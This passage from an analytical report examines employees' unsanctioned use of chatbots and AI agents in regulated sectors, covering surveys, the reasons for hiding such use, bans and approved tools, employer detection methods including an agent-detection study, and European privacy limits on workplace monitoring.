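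The survey covered people in law, tax, audit, accounting, compliance, risk and global trade, so its "government professionals" are presumably the state's lawyers, tax specialists and auditors rather than civil servants in general. It did not cover benefits clerks, police officers or planning officials.

Butler does not say how many of the 1,816 respondents worked in government, so the gap between 27% and 34% may be due to chance. A gap of this size could easily arise by chance with 100 government respondents, but that would be unlikely with 200 or more, at least if the sample was random. Even then, the gap could reflect a different mix of countries in the government group, since the respondents came from 62 countries with very different rules.

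An older academic survey, cited by Blease and colleagues, reached a wider range of public employees. In November 2023, 22% of 938 British public-sector professionals said they used generative AI, and 45% knew of colleagues who did. About a quarter of the respondents worked for the National Health Service and 15% for the emergency services, with others in education and social work. The 22% covers any use, approved or not, and is now three years old, so it mainly suggests that public employees took up chatbots early.

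Butler mentions citizens' records, law-enforcement data and classified material as information at stake, and warns that a chatbot's errors could pass unnoticed into memos, public statements and policy documents. Neither survey shows how often employees enter such information into chatbots. People also have little choice about giving information to the state when they claim benefits, for example, whereas someone who distrusts a law firm can hire another.

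Government and health care overlap. A state department ran the two facilities in the Washington State case, so their employees' chatbot use was a matter of both patient confidentiality and public administration.

### Law and finance

The 34% from Thomson Reuters is also the closest we have to a figure for law and accounting, since these professions make up much of the sample. But Thomson Reuters doesn't publish results by profession. The total could be 34%, for example, if 45% of the lawyers and 25% of the accountants used unsanctioned tools.

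The sample also includes in-house departments, so a tax manager at a furniture company could count towards the 34% alongside a partner in a law firm. It leaves out most bank employees. A bank's compliance officer could be in the survey, but a trader, a loan officer or a branch adviser would not fit any of the listed fields, so the 34% should not be quoted as a figure for finance.

Thomson Reuters says the 34% use unsanctioned tools in ways their organisation "can't see". Respondents can report what they do, but few of them know what their IT department logs. Thomson Reuters also sells CoCounsel, an AI product for professional work, and its chief executive writes in the foreword that general-purpose tools "are not sufficient" for such work. Most surveys of office workers in general also come from vendors.

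A second survey by the company allows a rough check. In Thomson Reuters' *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026), which covers law, tax and accounting, risk and fraud, and government, 40% of respondents said their organisation uses generative AI, up from 22% a year earlier. More than half used it personally. Even if everyone in the 40% was a personal user, at least 10% of respondents used generative AI while their organisation, as far as they knew, did not. The true share could be much higher, because many people in the 40% may not use AI themselves, or lower, if "personal use" includes use outside work. These results are compatible with an estimate of 34%, but also with many other estimates.

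Neither survey shows which tasks people do with the unsanctioned tools. Thomson Reuters lists legal judgments, financial disclosures, regulatory filings and client advice as work where small errors matter, but it does so to argue for better tools, not to report what staff do.

In law and finance, confidentiality often covers the existence of a matter as well as the personal details in it, so removing names may not be enough. A doctor can often remove a patient's name and still ask a useful question, as the Swedish physician did. But a lawyer who removes the names from a draft merger agreement may still leave in the price, the industry and the closing date, which could be enough to identify the companies. In finance, such a leak could move a share price before the deal is public.

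### Critical infrastructure

Australian energy, water and communications operators are a useful comparison because they are also heavily regulated but handle different kinds of confidential information. Of the 27 operators studied, 26 reported unsanctioned use. The other had blocked unapproved tools early on, and its representative had seen none since.

An operator counts among the 26 if even one employee uses ChatGPT, so the result is little guide to how many employees are involved. One executive's impression, given in an interview, was "close to 80 or 90% of people". Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues recruited through professional networks to understand how organisations deal with the practice, so they do not claim a representative percentage.

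The researchers did not measure anything on the operators' networks, so their findings about how widespread the use is, what staff do and how serious the incidents were rest on what people in the industry told them. A few of these findings originally came from logs, including the 1,300 data-loss alerts in a month and another operator's observation of "a huge volume of documents being uploaded into ChatGPT", but the interviewees passed them on from memory or from internal reports. An alert means that software matched a pattern, which it can do several times for one document or by mistake.

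Interviewees described ordinary office work. Employees drafted reports, emails and regulatory text, looked up complicated regulations, prepared training material and wrote some code. The documents they uploaded included engineering drawings, spreadsheets and regulatory submissions. In one case, code containing personal information led to a privacy breach. Several interviewees considered the incidents minor, and one said that the most sensitive systems were locked down and handled by a few well-trained people. An engineering drawing of a pumping station might interest an attacker even if it doesn't concern a privacy regulator, because it contains no personal data.

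Interviewees described people typing into chatbots. They had seen no unsanctioned AI agents, meaning systems that carry out a series of actions on their own. The interviews ended in April 2026, and this could have changed quickly since then.

### Do regulated staff use unapproved tools less than others?

| Sector | Source and sample | What counts | Figure | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
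| Health, US | Wolters Kluwer: 518 hospital clinicians and administrators, December 2025 | Having used an AI tool the organisation has not authorised | 17% | Fair: asks the right question, but a vendor's online survey |
| Health, UK | Nuffield Trust: 2,108 GPs, 2025 | Using an AI tool the GP obtained independently | 15% | Fairly good: large survey, but some tools may have had approval |
| Health, UK | Blease and colleagues: 1,005 GPs, January 2025 | Having used ChatGPT in clinical practice, approved or not | 17.5% | Fairly good on use; does not measure approval of specific tools |
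| Health, US | Bagla and colleagues: 54 staff at one hospital, 2025 | Using any AI in clinical work without the hospital's endorsement | 67%; at least 11% for general-purpose chatbots | Good for that hospital, too small for others |
| Health, US | Carter: 1,136 nurses, June–July 2026 | Any work use of generative AI in the past year, approved or not | 65% | Weak for unsanctioned use; some contradictory answers |
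| Government | Butler: government professionals in the Thomson Reuters survey, number not given | Using AI tools the organisation has not sanctioned | About 27% | Weak: vendor's survey, narrow range of jobs |
| Law, accounting and related fields | Thomson Reuters: 1,816 professionals in 62 countries, March–April 2026 | Using AI tools the organisation has not sanctioned | 34% | Weak for any one profession: no separate results |
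| Critical infrastructure, Australia | Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues: 32 interviewees at 27 operators, 2025–26 | Management aware of any unsanctioned use | 26 of 27 operators | Good on tasks, no measure of how many staff |

The data do not show whether regulated staff use unapproved tools less than other office workers. The rates for regulated staff (17%, 27% and 34%) are below the 44% to 66% in the general surveys, but those surveys asked different questions, and PagerDuty, which reported the 66%, left out people who had never used AI for work. The comparison within the Thomson Reuters survey avoids differences in wording, but it compares government lawyers and accountants with mostly private ones, and almost everyone in it belongs to a profession with duties of confidentiality.

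The low figure for hospitals is harder to dismiss. Clinicians spend much of the day away from a desk, which might explain why few of them use chatbots. But the administrators in the same survey do office work, and only 19% of them reported using an unauthorised tool, compared with BlackFog's figure of 49% for British and American office workers. More than half of the Wolters Kluwer respondents said they frequently use AI tools or rely on them for their work, so hospital staff do not seem to avoid AI.

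Hospital staff may report less use because their employers supply more of what they need, or because strict privacy rules deter them. But the same rules give them more to lose by answering honestly, so a questionnaire could show a low figure whether staff avoid chatbots or conceal their use.

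## Why do employees do it, and do bans or approved tools reduce it?

Employees use unapproved chatbots mainly to save time, often because the approved tool is awkward or doesn't exist. Many keep quiet about it with good reason, as experiments suggest that people tend to think less of colleagues who use AI. It is much less clear whether bans or approved tools reduce the practice. Nobody seems to have published measurements of unsanctioned use at an organisation before and after it banned chatbots or introduced an approved tool, so the evidence comes from interviews, the logs of approved tools and one theoretical model.

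### Time pressure, missing tools and unclear rules

In a 2026 survey by Ricoh, which sells office technology, 45% of workers said they use unapproved AI tools at least once a month to finish work faster, and 53% blamed the approved tools for adding work and friction. Canadian HR Reporter's *Why do employees keep turning to shadow AI?* (2026) calls speed the most common reason. Since 53% is the larger figure, the two percentages may refer to different groups. The reasons also overlap, because an employee who finds the approved tool tedious is also trying to save time.

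Hospital staff gave similar reasons in the Wolters Kluwer survey. Nearly half wanted a faster workflow, and a third said their workplace lacked the approved tools they wanted, according to Healthcare Brew's *‘Shadow AI’ continues to lurk in healthcare settings*. Both figures presumably cover only the 17% who had used an unauthorised tool.

Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues heard several explanations for why approved tools arrive late. Some Australian operators plan in cycles of four or five years, and one interviewee said a company that does so is "not nimble enough to take advantage of an emerging technology". An approved tool also costs money, whereas anyone can open a free chatbot account in minutes. If some of a company's databases date from the 1980s, an outside chatbot can also look like the quickest way to pull information together.

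Unclear rules account for some of the use. *Over half of municipal workers are using AI* (NL Times, 2025) reports that 55% of Dutch municipal employees use AI tools at work, with no formal guidelines or support. The Dutch data protection authority says that staff use chatbots on their own initiative and that many businesses have no policy yet, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch DPA warns employers of AI data breaches*. *AI in the Workplace* (Westhoeve, 2026) blames ignorance and convenience, not malice, for city employees in Eindhoven uploading personal data to public AI tools. But two-thirds of the AI users in PagerDuty's survey went ahead even though they believed company policy did not allow it, so clearer rules would not have stopped them.

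Managers often set the example. In the Cybernews survey, executives and senior managers were far more likely than employees as a whole to use unapproved tools. Several of the Australian interviewees said that staff took executives' enthusiasm for AI as permission to experiment. One had used an unapproved tool to prepare a technical report. Another expected to block public chatbots only "after we've given them a corporate-sanctioned version". Providing the approved tool first is sensible, but until the block is in place, staff learn that nobody enforces the rule.

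People gave these reasons to explain their own behavior or their staff's. Saving time is easier to admit than not knowing how to do a task, so people may leave less flattering motives out of their survey answers.

### Why employees keep quiet

Over half of the employees in the Melbourne and KPMG study had avoided revealing that they used AI. In four experiments with more than 4,400 participants, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) tested whether people who admit using AI are judged less favorably, and reported the results in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*. Dolan (2025) describes each experiment in *People who use AI may pay a social price*.

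In the first experiment, 497 people imagined doing a work task with either generative AI or an ordinary dashboard tool. The AI group expected managers and colleagues to think them lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and they were less willing to say what they had used. In the second, 1,215 participants read short descriptions of employees who had help from AI, help from a colleague or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent than the others, which suggests that the first group's worries were justified.

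The third and fourth experiments found limits to this penalty. In the third, 1,718 people played hiring managers, and their pay depended on the candidate's performance. Those who never used AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't use it either, while frequent users tended to prefer candidates who used it daily. In the fourth, the penalty disappeared when the job was digital and clearly suited to AI.

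In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that trust fell each time someone disclosed using AI, though by less among people with a favourable attitude to technology. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports the size of some of these drops: students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned of AI grading, and clients placed 20% less trust in graphic designers who disclosed AI use. Trust still fell when people said that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had reviewed it. It fell furthest when a third party exposed the use.

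Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employee who admits using a chatbot loses 10 points of trust and one who is caught loses 20. Staying silent then loses less trust on average whenever the chance of being caught is below one half, and for a chatbot on a private phone it is probably far below that.

In a later experiment, reported in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann asked 94 people to imagine working at a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. One group also saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT. Average trust in him was 2.38 in that group and 2.81 in the other, a difference of about half a standard deviation. With so few participants, the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.8 points. People may also object to AI more in a dismissal letter than in a routine report.

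The effect was larger among clinicians. Yang, Dai and colleagues asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins to rate a fictional doctor treating a patient with diabetes (*Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, 2025). On a scale of 1 to 7, the doctor's clinical skill scored 5.93 without AI, 4.99 when the doctor used AI to check a decision and 3.79 when AI was the main decision-making tool. The drops were roughly 0.6 and 1.5 standard deviations.

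The bigger drop may reflect a fair judgement rather than prejudice, because a doctor who leaves the decision to a chatbot may well be practising worse medicine. The checking scenario is a fairer test of prejudice, and the doctor still scored almost a full point lower in it. Only about 7% of invited clinicians completed the survey, which ran in August and September 2024. Respondents rated AI moderately useful for accurate assessments (4.30) and thought a version customised for their institution would be more useful (4.96).

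Patients' reactions matter too. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a doctor as less competent, trustworthy and empathic if the description mentioned AI. The drops were small (competence fell from 3.85 to between 3.58 and 3.71), but they appeared even when the doctor used AI only for administration. Willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 to 3.32 for administrative use, and further for diagnosis or treatment.

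These studies record opinions about fictional or unfamiliar people, whereas *Barriers to AI Adoption* reports a field experiment on behaviour. In it, 450 remote workers who hoped for a contract extension sorted images with the help of AI recommendations. They followed the recommendations less often when their evaluator could see that they did, and their work got worse. These workers couldn't turn to a private chatbot instead, but office workers usually can. Some employees may therefore prefer a personal account because their employer can read the managed one, though none of these experiments tested this.

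In Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, roughly three in four American knowledge workers said they are open about their AI use with managers and peers. Yet in the software company's experiment, people were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a colleague for an important project if the colleague disclosed using AI, even though the work was identical. Workers can be open about using AI in general and still not mention it when they hand in a particular document.

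The penalty also varies by setting and may be fading. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of news readers, found that not every AI disclosure lowers trust. *Inspired or entitled?* argues that AI use reveals less about a person as the tools become standard.

None of the experiments involved a tool the employer had forbidden. An employee who uses a forbidden tool has both the AI use and the broken rule to hide. If the employer approves the tool, the employee no longer breaks a rule but still has the AI use to hide.

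### Do bans push use out of sight?

A common argument against bans is that employees will keep using chatbots in secret. This is plausible but hard to test, because a ban looks more successful when employees hide their use well.

The one Australian operator that reported no unsanctioned use credited its early blocking of unapproved tools. It may be right, but the study did not measure what the operator's staff did on their own devices. Interviewees elsewhere doubted that strict blocking could work, and many preferred to monitor use and talk to the people involved. Most had never tried a complete ban, so their doubts are informed guesses.

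Samsung allowed ChatGPT in 2023 and later banned it. Within about twenty days of the company allowing it, three engineers had entered confidential source code, defect-detection algorithms and a meeting transcript, according to Bello and Hastings (2026) in *Governing Bring Your Own AI*. The case shows how quickly information can leak when a company opens access without other safeguards. Bello and Hastings also use it to argue that bans are weak, but they give no figures for chatbot use after the ban.

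In a reported 2026 case, a community bank employee used a personal account and a personal device to upload customers' names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers to an unapproved AI application. The bank responded by blocking unapproved AI sites and tightening access to its data. The tighter access was probably the more useful measure, because blocking sites on the bank's own network does little about a personal device with a mobile connection.

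Bello and Hastings also built a model of "bring your own AI", meaning employees' use of personal AI accounts for work. Canale and Soulis, in their November 2026 detection study, cite it to support the claim that prohibition alone does not solve the problem. Bello and Hastings took some of the model's values from the literature and assumed others, and they describe it as directional rather than empirical.

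The model places employers on five levels, from prohibition at Level 1 to "optimized" governance at Level 5. For each level it counts how many of seven kinds of technical control the employer runs, such as data-loss prevention or web filtering, and divides by seven to give a coverage score, T. It then calculates a gap, which is roughly the share of protection in existing risk-management frameworks that the employer cannot enforce on personal accounts:

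gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.9 × T)

The gap's starting value of 0.77 depends mainly on the assumption that only a quarter of the frameworks' nominal protection still works when the employee owns the account. The gap stays at 0.77 at Level 1, where T is 0, and shrinks to 0.08 with all seven controls, where T is 1.

T is 0 at Level 1 because Bello and Hastings define prohibition as a written ban with no technical controls. Their finding that a ban leaves risk near the baseline therefore follows from the definition. If an employer added one of the seven controls, such as a web filter, to its ban, the same formula would give 0.67. The formula also has no term for how employees respond, so its result is the same whether everyone obeys the ban or nobody does, and it can't be used to determine whether bans lead employees to hide their use.

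### Do approved tools bring it back into view?

Many staff never try an approved tool, contrary to the claim that they will move to a good one, where the employer can see what they do. In *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot*, Rader, Rai and colleagues (2026) studied the first 14 months of an approved chatbot at Boston Children's Hospital, starting in December 2023. All of the roughly 15,800 employees could ask for access, and 2,149 (13.6%) did, but only 1,134 (about 7% of all staff) ever used it.

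The hospital asked people who had signed up for the chatbot but barely or never used it why they hadn't used it more. Of the 142 who answered, half had not found time to explore it and 22% could not work out how to use it. Some said they had another AI platform. The approved chatbot was also less convenient than a public one, because staff had to explain in a form why they wanted it and keep within a monthly limit, and new models arrived several months after their public release. The researchers did not measure how many of the other employees were using public chatbots instead.

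Employees seem to use approved tools more when they are convenient. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a hospital that built an assistant into its patient-record system. Over five months, 1,028 people used it, 55% of them at least once a week. In Boston, 44% of the longer-term users had used the chatbot in only one or two months. The comparison is rough because the hospitals and periods differ. Users of the built-in assistant also averaged only about 15 conversations each.

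An employer can also make the approved tool compulsory. At the company in *When Less Is More* (2026), only 14.8% of the employees studied had tried the approved assistant by the end of March 2025. The company then set a target of 200 queries, and a month later the share was 46%. A requirement can get people to open the tool, but they can meet the target and still use their personal accounts.

When employees do switch to an approved tool, their employer can learn a lot about how they use it. *Uses of generative AI by non-clinician staff at an academic medical center* analyses 30,503 chat threads, most of them about ordinary tasks such as emails and documents. The threads also included personal questions and some prompts that called for clinical judgement, which were outside the tool's purpose. A hospital can respond to such findings with training or a different tool.

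Whether approved tools replace unapproved ones is less certain. Interviewees at several Australian operators said staff kept using public chatbots after the approved tool arrived, particularly where they thought it lacked functions or was hard to get. A third of BlackFog's respondents use the free version of a tool their company has approved. But Jessica Lamb, a partner at McKinsey, told Healthcare Brew that shadow AI is "much less of a problem now" because most health organisations have an approved model and clearer rules. That is one consultant's impression, but it fits the falling share of personal-account use in LayerX's data.

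Approved tools probably draw some use away from personal accounts if they are good and easy to access. They also make a later ban easier to justify. At least two of the Australian operators restricted public chatbots only after staff had an alternative.

### When one disclosure is too many

A ban that many employees ignore can still be worthwhile if a single disclosure does lasting damage. Suppose staff paste confidential text into public chatbots 100 times a year and the employer notices 60 of these cases. A ban cuts the total to 60, but staff hide their chatbot use better and the employer notices only five. Total disclosures fall by 40, but unnoticed ones rise from 40 to 55. This is a dilemma for patient data, because a hospital can warn patients and ask for deletion only if it knows what happened. If the text is worthless once it has leaked, noticing the leak helps much less and the lower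 total matters more.

A law firm or legal department has good reason to forbid outright the use of consumer chatbots for legal messages or case strategy, because such use can forfeit legal privilege, which protects communications between lawyers and clients from disclosure. In June 2026, a Rotterdam judge ruled in a case where investigators had found, on seized devices, that a suspect had used ChatGPT to draft a message to his lawyer. According to CMS's *One prompt can cost you privilege*, the ruling confirmed that anyone in an organisation who uses a consumer AI tool in this way can cause it to lose privilege. Bello and Hastings describe a similar 2026 American ruling, *Heppner*, about case strategy that a defendant had entered into a consumer chatbot. Both cases involved defendants, not employees.

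Some governments have banned a single chatbot. The OECD's *Netherlands bans DeepSeek AI chatbot for public officials* (2025) reports that the Netherlands barred civil servants from using DeepSeek after its data protection authority warned that uploads could breach privacy law and send information to China, and that Taiwan, Italy and Australia took similar steps. A ban this narrow gives staff less reason to hide their chatbot use, because they can do the same work with another chatbot.

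In *GenAI in the public sector*, which discusses default prohibitions in Ireland and the Netherlands, the law scholar Sanchez-Graells argues that public bodies should not use generative AI at all for work that must meet strict standards of good administration and factual accuracy. Moving staff to managed accounts would not answer this objection, because it concerns errors as well as leaks. Sanchez-Graells also warns that suppliers are adding AI to software that public bodies already use, so an official could break such a ban without opening a chatbot.

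## What can an employer detect?

If an employer has already installed the right tools on a computer it manages, it can detect nearly everything an employee does with a chatbot there, including the text. A hospital with such tools could detect a doctor pasting a discharge letter into a personal ChatGPT account. With only ordinary network logs, an employer learns little more than that somebody visited the site, and it can detect almost nothing on a private phone with a mobile connection.

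### Network and domain-name logs

Before a browser opens a website, it looks up the site's numerical address, and the hospital's domain-name server can log the request. The log might show that a computer looked up ChatGPT's address at 14:10, but not whether the doctor sent anything. A firewall or proxy that staff web traffic passes through can also record how long the connection lasted and how much data went in each direction. A large batch of scanned records might stand out, but a discharge letter wouldn't, because it is only a few kilobytes of text.

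Employers can buy tools that sort through these logs. Microsoft's Defender for Cloud Apps compares them with a catalogue of more than 31,000 cloud applications, and by default it can't discover any that aren't in it. Administrators can filter the results for generative AI, as Microsoft's *Discover AI apps* explains. They can also look up who uploaded a lot of data and where it went, but according to Microsoft's *Working with discovered apps*, this works only if the firewall or proxy records the target web addresses.

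An employer that has traced web activity to a computer still has to link that computer to a person. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 29 aprile 2025* (2025), a decision by the Italian data protection authority, describes how the regional government of Lombardy could do this by combining records from three contractors. One logged the websites visited from each network address, another knew which machine had used that address, and the third knew which employee the machine belonged to. On a ward where several doctors share a computer, the same method could point to the wrong doctor unless the hospital also checked who was logged in.

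Encryption hides the text of a chatbot exchange, but patterns in the encrypted traffic can reveal some of its content. Canale and Soulis cite a study in which researchers used these patterns to reconstruct 27% of the responses and infer the topic of 53%. An employer would need specially trained models to do this and would get only a probable answer, so it is hardly a practical way to find one discharge letter.

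### Tools that read the text

Some employers use equipment that decrypts staff traffic, checks the contents and encrypts them again before sending them on. In the example, the hospital could then read the whole letter, including the patient's name, and ChatGPT's answer. It could usually also tell which account the doctor was using. Tenant restrictions rely on this information to block personal accounts.

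Instead of reading all of this themselves, employers can search it with data-loss-prevention software, whose rules either block a transfer or warn the user. In Microsoft's example, an employee who pastes credit card numbers into ChatGPT sees a warning that they can override.

Card numbers are easy to find because they follow a fixed format, but a discharge letter is harder. A rule for the hospital's patient numbers would catch the letter only if it contained one, while a rule for names and diagnoses could flag much of the hospital's ordinary correspondence. Microsoft's *Block sensitive data going to sanctioned AI apps* advises employers to run new rules in simulation first and check for false positives. One of the Australian operators had roughly 60 such alerts every working day.

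Browser tools can read text before the browser encrypts it. In Microsoft's Edge browser, an employer can inspect what staff type or paste into a prompt and stop it from leaving the computer. Microsoft lists four consumer chatbots for this function: ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and the consumer version of Copilot. According to Microsoft, employers need a browser extension on Windows to detect visits to outside chatbots through its insider-risk tool and to apply rules on pasting in Chrome.

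An employer can also keep a copy of the conversation. If the employer turns on content capture, Microsoft's tools store the prompts and responses in the employee's work mailbox, where the employer can search them and set how long to keep them. The browser version works only in Edge and only for the same four chatbots, though a separate network tool can also retain conversations. The hospital could still have the doctor's chat after the doctor deleted it from a personal account.

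None of this works retroactively. The hospital would first have to set up billing for the service, enrol its computers or connect its network equipment, and write a policy that captures content. Even then, only staff with a special viewing role can read the prompts. This information also comes from a seller's descriptions of its products, which don't measure how much the products catch.

Software that lists the programs on a computer is less useful because it would find the ChatGPT desktop app but not a chat in a browser tab. An investigator who examines the computer later may learn more. Canale and Soulis cite forensic work on the ChatGPT app for Windows that recovered traces even after deletion.

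### When the alerts worked

In January 2026, Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT. The documents were marked "for official use only" but were not classified. Cyber Security News' *CISA Chief Uploaded Sensitive Documents into Public ChatGPT* dates the uploads to early August 2025 and reports that security sensors flagged them repeatedly. CISA's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), then reviewed whether federal information had been exposed, according to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*.

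Gottumukkala reportedly had an exception. Mediaite's *Trump's Cyber Chief Uploaded Sensitive Files To ChatGPT* recounts that DHS had blocked ChatGPT for most of its staff, and that he had asked the office of CISA's chief information officer for access soon after he arrived in May 2025. A CISA spokeswoman confirmed the exception in MeriTalk's *CISA confirms acting director used ChatGPT under short term exception*, saying he had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place" and that the use was "short-term and limited".

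Her statement confirms the permission and the use of ChatGPT. The details of the uploads and alerts come from four DHS officials who spoke to Politico. The other press accounts repeat Politico's report, and Senator Charles Grassley's letter to CISA cites it, so neither the accounts nor the letter independently confirms those details.

If the officials are right, the department did well to keep monitoring a senior person who had special access. The alerts probably also stood out because so few people at DHS could use ChatGPT. A similar alert would be easier to overlook at a hospital where hundreds of staff use it every day. The case is also closer to using an approved tool for an unapproved purpose than to using a forbidden one. The alerts evidently did not stop the files from leaving.

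### Blind spots

All these methods depend on the employee using a device or network that the employer controls, so they miss a doctor who photographs the screen with a private phone. Work laptops are outside the office network much of the time, and the employer then needs software on the laptop itself to see the traffic.

AI features inside approved software are hard to distinguish from the rest of that software. If a hospital's word processor summarises a document, the network log may show only a connection to a familiar supplier. Some AI models run entirely on the employee's computer, so using them creates no outside traffic.

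An employer that gets no alerts may therefore have no unsanctioned use, or may have some that it cannot detect. Canale and Soulis designed their detection software to list in each report what it could not check, which seems a sensible precaution for any such tool.

### Why agents are harder to see

That software looks for AI agents. In an agent, a language model selects each action and other tools carry it out on the computer, with the user's permissions. A chatbot can shorten a letter that a doctor pastes in, whereas an agent could open a folder of letters, shorten them all and save the results.

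A chatbot in a browser has a recognisable web address. An agent usually contacts a model through an interface meant for programs, so the network log shows an encrypted connection, often to an address shared with unrelated websites. The log doesn't show which program opened the connection, so an approved application and a home-made script look the same if they use the same AI provider. The script may be only a few dozen lines long, and because nobody installed it, it won't appear in the employer's software inventory.

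An employer could instead look for behaviour typical of agents, many of which keep a connection open to a remote service and run commands on the computer. Canale and Soulis tested two such rules on Windows. The narrower rule flags a script-running program, such as Python, if it has an encrypted web connection and has also started a command shell, which carries out typed commands. The broader rule flags any program that meets both conditions.

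Plenty of harmless software also does both. Canale and Soulis call two programs "behavioural twins" if they behave identically but differ in identity, meaning the names of the software and of the services it contacts. If an agent has a harmless twin, a detector that uses only behaviour must flag both or neither.

The test used 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 harmless workloads, and was repeated 5 times on one laptop. The components were AI software that isn't an agent by itself, such as a script that calls a model but has no tools. Most of the synthetic agents contacted real AI services with an invalid key, so that no prompt was sent, and ran a harmless command every few seconds. Three of the harmless workloads ran the same scripts as three of the agents but contacted an ordinary service, such as a public index of Python packages.

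Both behaviour rules flagged all three twins and a routine software installation. On the same laptop, the broader rule also flagged a code editor and Windows Explorer, the program that displays files and folders.

Agent Detector, the tool Canale and Soulis wrote, also identifies the AI service a program connects to. It compares the program's connections with a catalogue of 184 entries for AI services, using either the computer's recent domain-name lookups or a range of addresses that the provider has reserved for its AI service. It then checks whether the program also runs commands. It uses separate rules for local models and some other cases.

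| Detection method | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 | AI components found, of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrower behaviour rule | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Broader behaviour rule | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 3 |

A program counts as found in the table if the method flagged it in at least three of the five runs with an ordinary user's rights. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that Agent Detector's perfect score overstates its performance. It found two of the agents in only three runs, and they had corrected the tool after it made mistakes on some of the same test programs. The test also included too few programs to rank the methods with statistical confidence. A behaviour rule that also used the timing and volume of traffic might do better than the two they tested, but they left that for later work.

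The test also favoured Agent Detector because the tool scanned within seconds of each agent starting. Windows caches a domain-name lookup for only a few minutes, and after that the tool can't identify a connection to an AI service that shares its IP address with other sites. In normal use the tool scans once an hour, so it would usually miss an agent that opened such a connection well before the scan.

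Another experiment used an agent that contacted an AI service every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds later. Canale and Soulis scanned for it 40 times at random moments. The connection was open during 18 of the scans, and the tool detected the agent in 15 of the 40, or 38% (95% confidence interval 23% to 54%).

How much this matters depends on how long an agent runs. If this one ran for eight hours, eight independent hourly scans would have about a 98% chance of finding it at least once. If it ran for only ten minutes, the chance would be about 6%, because an hourly scan would probably miss those ten minutes. Real agents may keep their connections open for longer or shorter than this one did, and nobody has yet tried the tool on a whole organisation's computers.

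Agent Detector would not help with the discharge letter, because it is designed to ignore browsers and never reads prompts. It might find a script that a hospital employee had written to summarise letters, but the hospital would still have to find out which patients' letters the script had sent.

### How far employers may go

Employers can technically detect more than European data protection law generally allows. They need a legal basis for monitoring, and consent is rarely valid because employees can't freely refuse. Private employers typically rely on their legitimate interest in protecting their systems. Canale and Soulis note that public authorities can't use this basis for their official tasks, so a public hospital may need another basis.

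The monitoring must also be proportionate, meaning necessary for its purpose and no more intrusive than it has to be. In 2017, the Article 29 Working Party, then the advisory body of the EU's data protection authorities, applied this test to several of the tools described above. Its opinion predates ChatGPT and deals mainly with the law before the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but it also looks ahead to the GDPR, whose principles are much the same.

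The Working Party considered it disproportionate to decrypt traffic in order to monitor everything employees do online. It recommended setting up the equipment to avoid permanent logs, for instance by blocking suspicious traffic and letting the employee ask for a review. It also suggested leaving private webmail, online banking and health websites uninspected. Chatbots are hard to fit into such a list because the same account can serve both work and private purposes. A nurse might use ChatGPT to rewrite a patient's letter and, during a break, to ask about her own illness.

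The Working Party accepted data-loss-prevention rules if the employer could justify them and limited the harm from false positives. It wanted staff to know the rules and to get a warning before a suspicious email went out, so they could cancel it. The same approach would suit the discharge letter, because a warning could protect the patient without anyone at the hospital having to read the doctor's chats.

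Private phones have more protection. In the Working Party's view, employers may not in principle access parts of a private device that are presumably for private use, such as the folder of photographs. The doctor's picture of the screen would be in that folder.

The Working Party also preferred prevention to detection. It advised employers to block a website if doing so could replace continuous monitoring of all communications. This is reasonable on privacy grounds, but it makes the problem with bans harder to solve. A hospital that blocks ChatGPT and keeps few logs respects its staff's privacy but learns little about whether they now use chatbots on their phones instead.

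The Lombardy decision shows how strictly a regulator can apply these principles. The region kept its employees' browsing logs, including failed attempts to open blocked sites, for 365 days. It argued that no single contractor could identify an employee, that it had never used the logs to check on anyone's behaviour, and that it needed them for network security. Garante Privacy still found the system disproportionate, because the region could identify people by combining its contractors' data. The region had also started collecting the logs without first reaching the agreement with the unions that Italian law required.

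The authority fined the region €50,000, half of it for keeping the browsing logs too long, according to DLA Piper's *The Garante issues first GDPR fine over employees email metadata privacy breach* (2025). It ordered the region to anonymise the logs after 90 days. ADVANT Nctm's *Il Garante interviene sull'estensione del periodo di conservazione oltre i 21 giorni* reports that the region also had to anonymise records of attempts to open blocked sites and encrypt the data linking devices to employees.

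Anonymous counts of failed attempts to open ChatGPT would be enough to help an employer find out which departments need an approved tool, but they would not identify the person behind a particular leak. Under the limits imposed on Lombardy, a hospital that heard of a leak after four months could no longer use its browsing logs to identify the employee.

In France, companies with at least 50 employees must consult the works council before they introduce monitoring, and no employer may collect personal information about staff without first telling them about the device it uses. Canale and Soulis made Agent Detector display a notice that users must acknowledge. They contrast this with Microsoft's own agent-discovery scans. In its guidance, Microsoft tells administrators that end users "are not notified or affected" by these scans. An employer in France would have to inform its staff in some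 other way before using a tool that doesn't notify them.

Monitoring also takes continuing work. Providers change their products and addresses, so a catalogue of AI services soon goes out of date. Canale and Soulis found gaps in their own catalogue while writing the study. A hospital that records prompts has to protect those records, which hold another copy of any patient data entered and any private questions staff asked.

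## What happens to records and audit trails?

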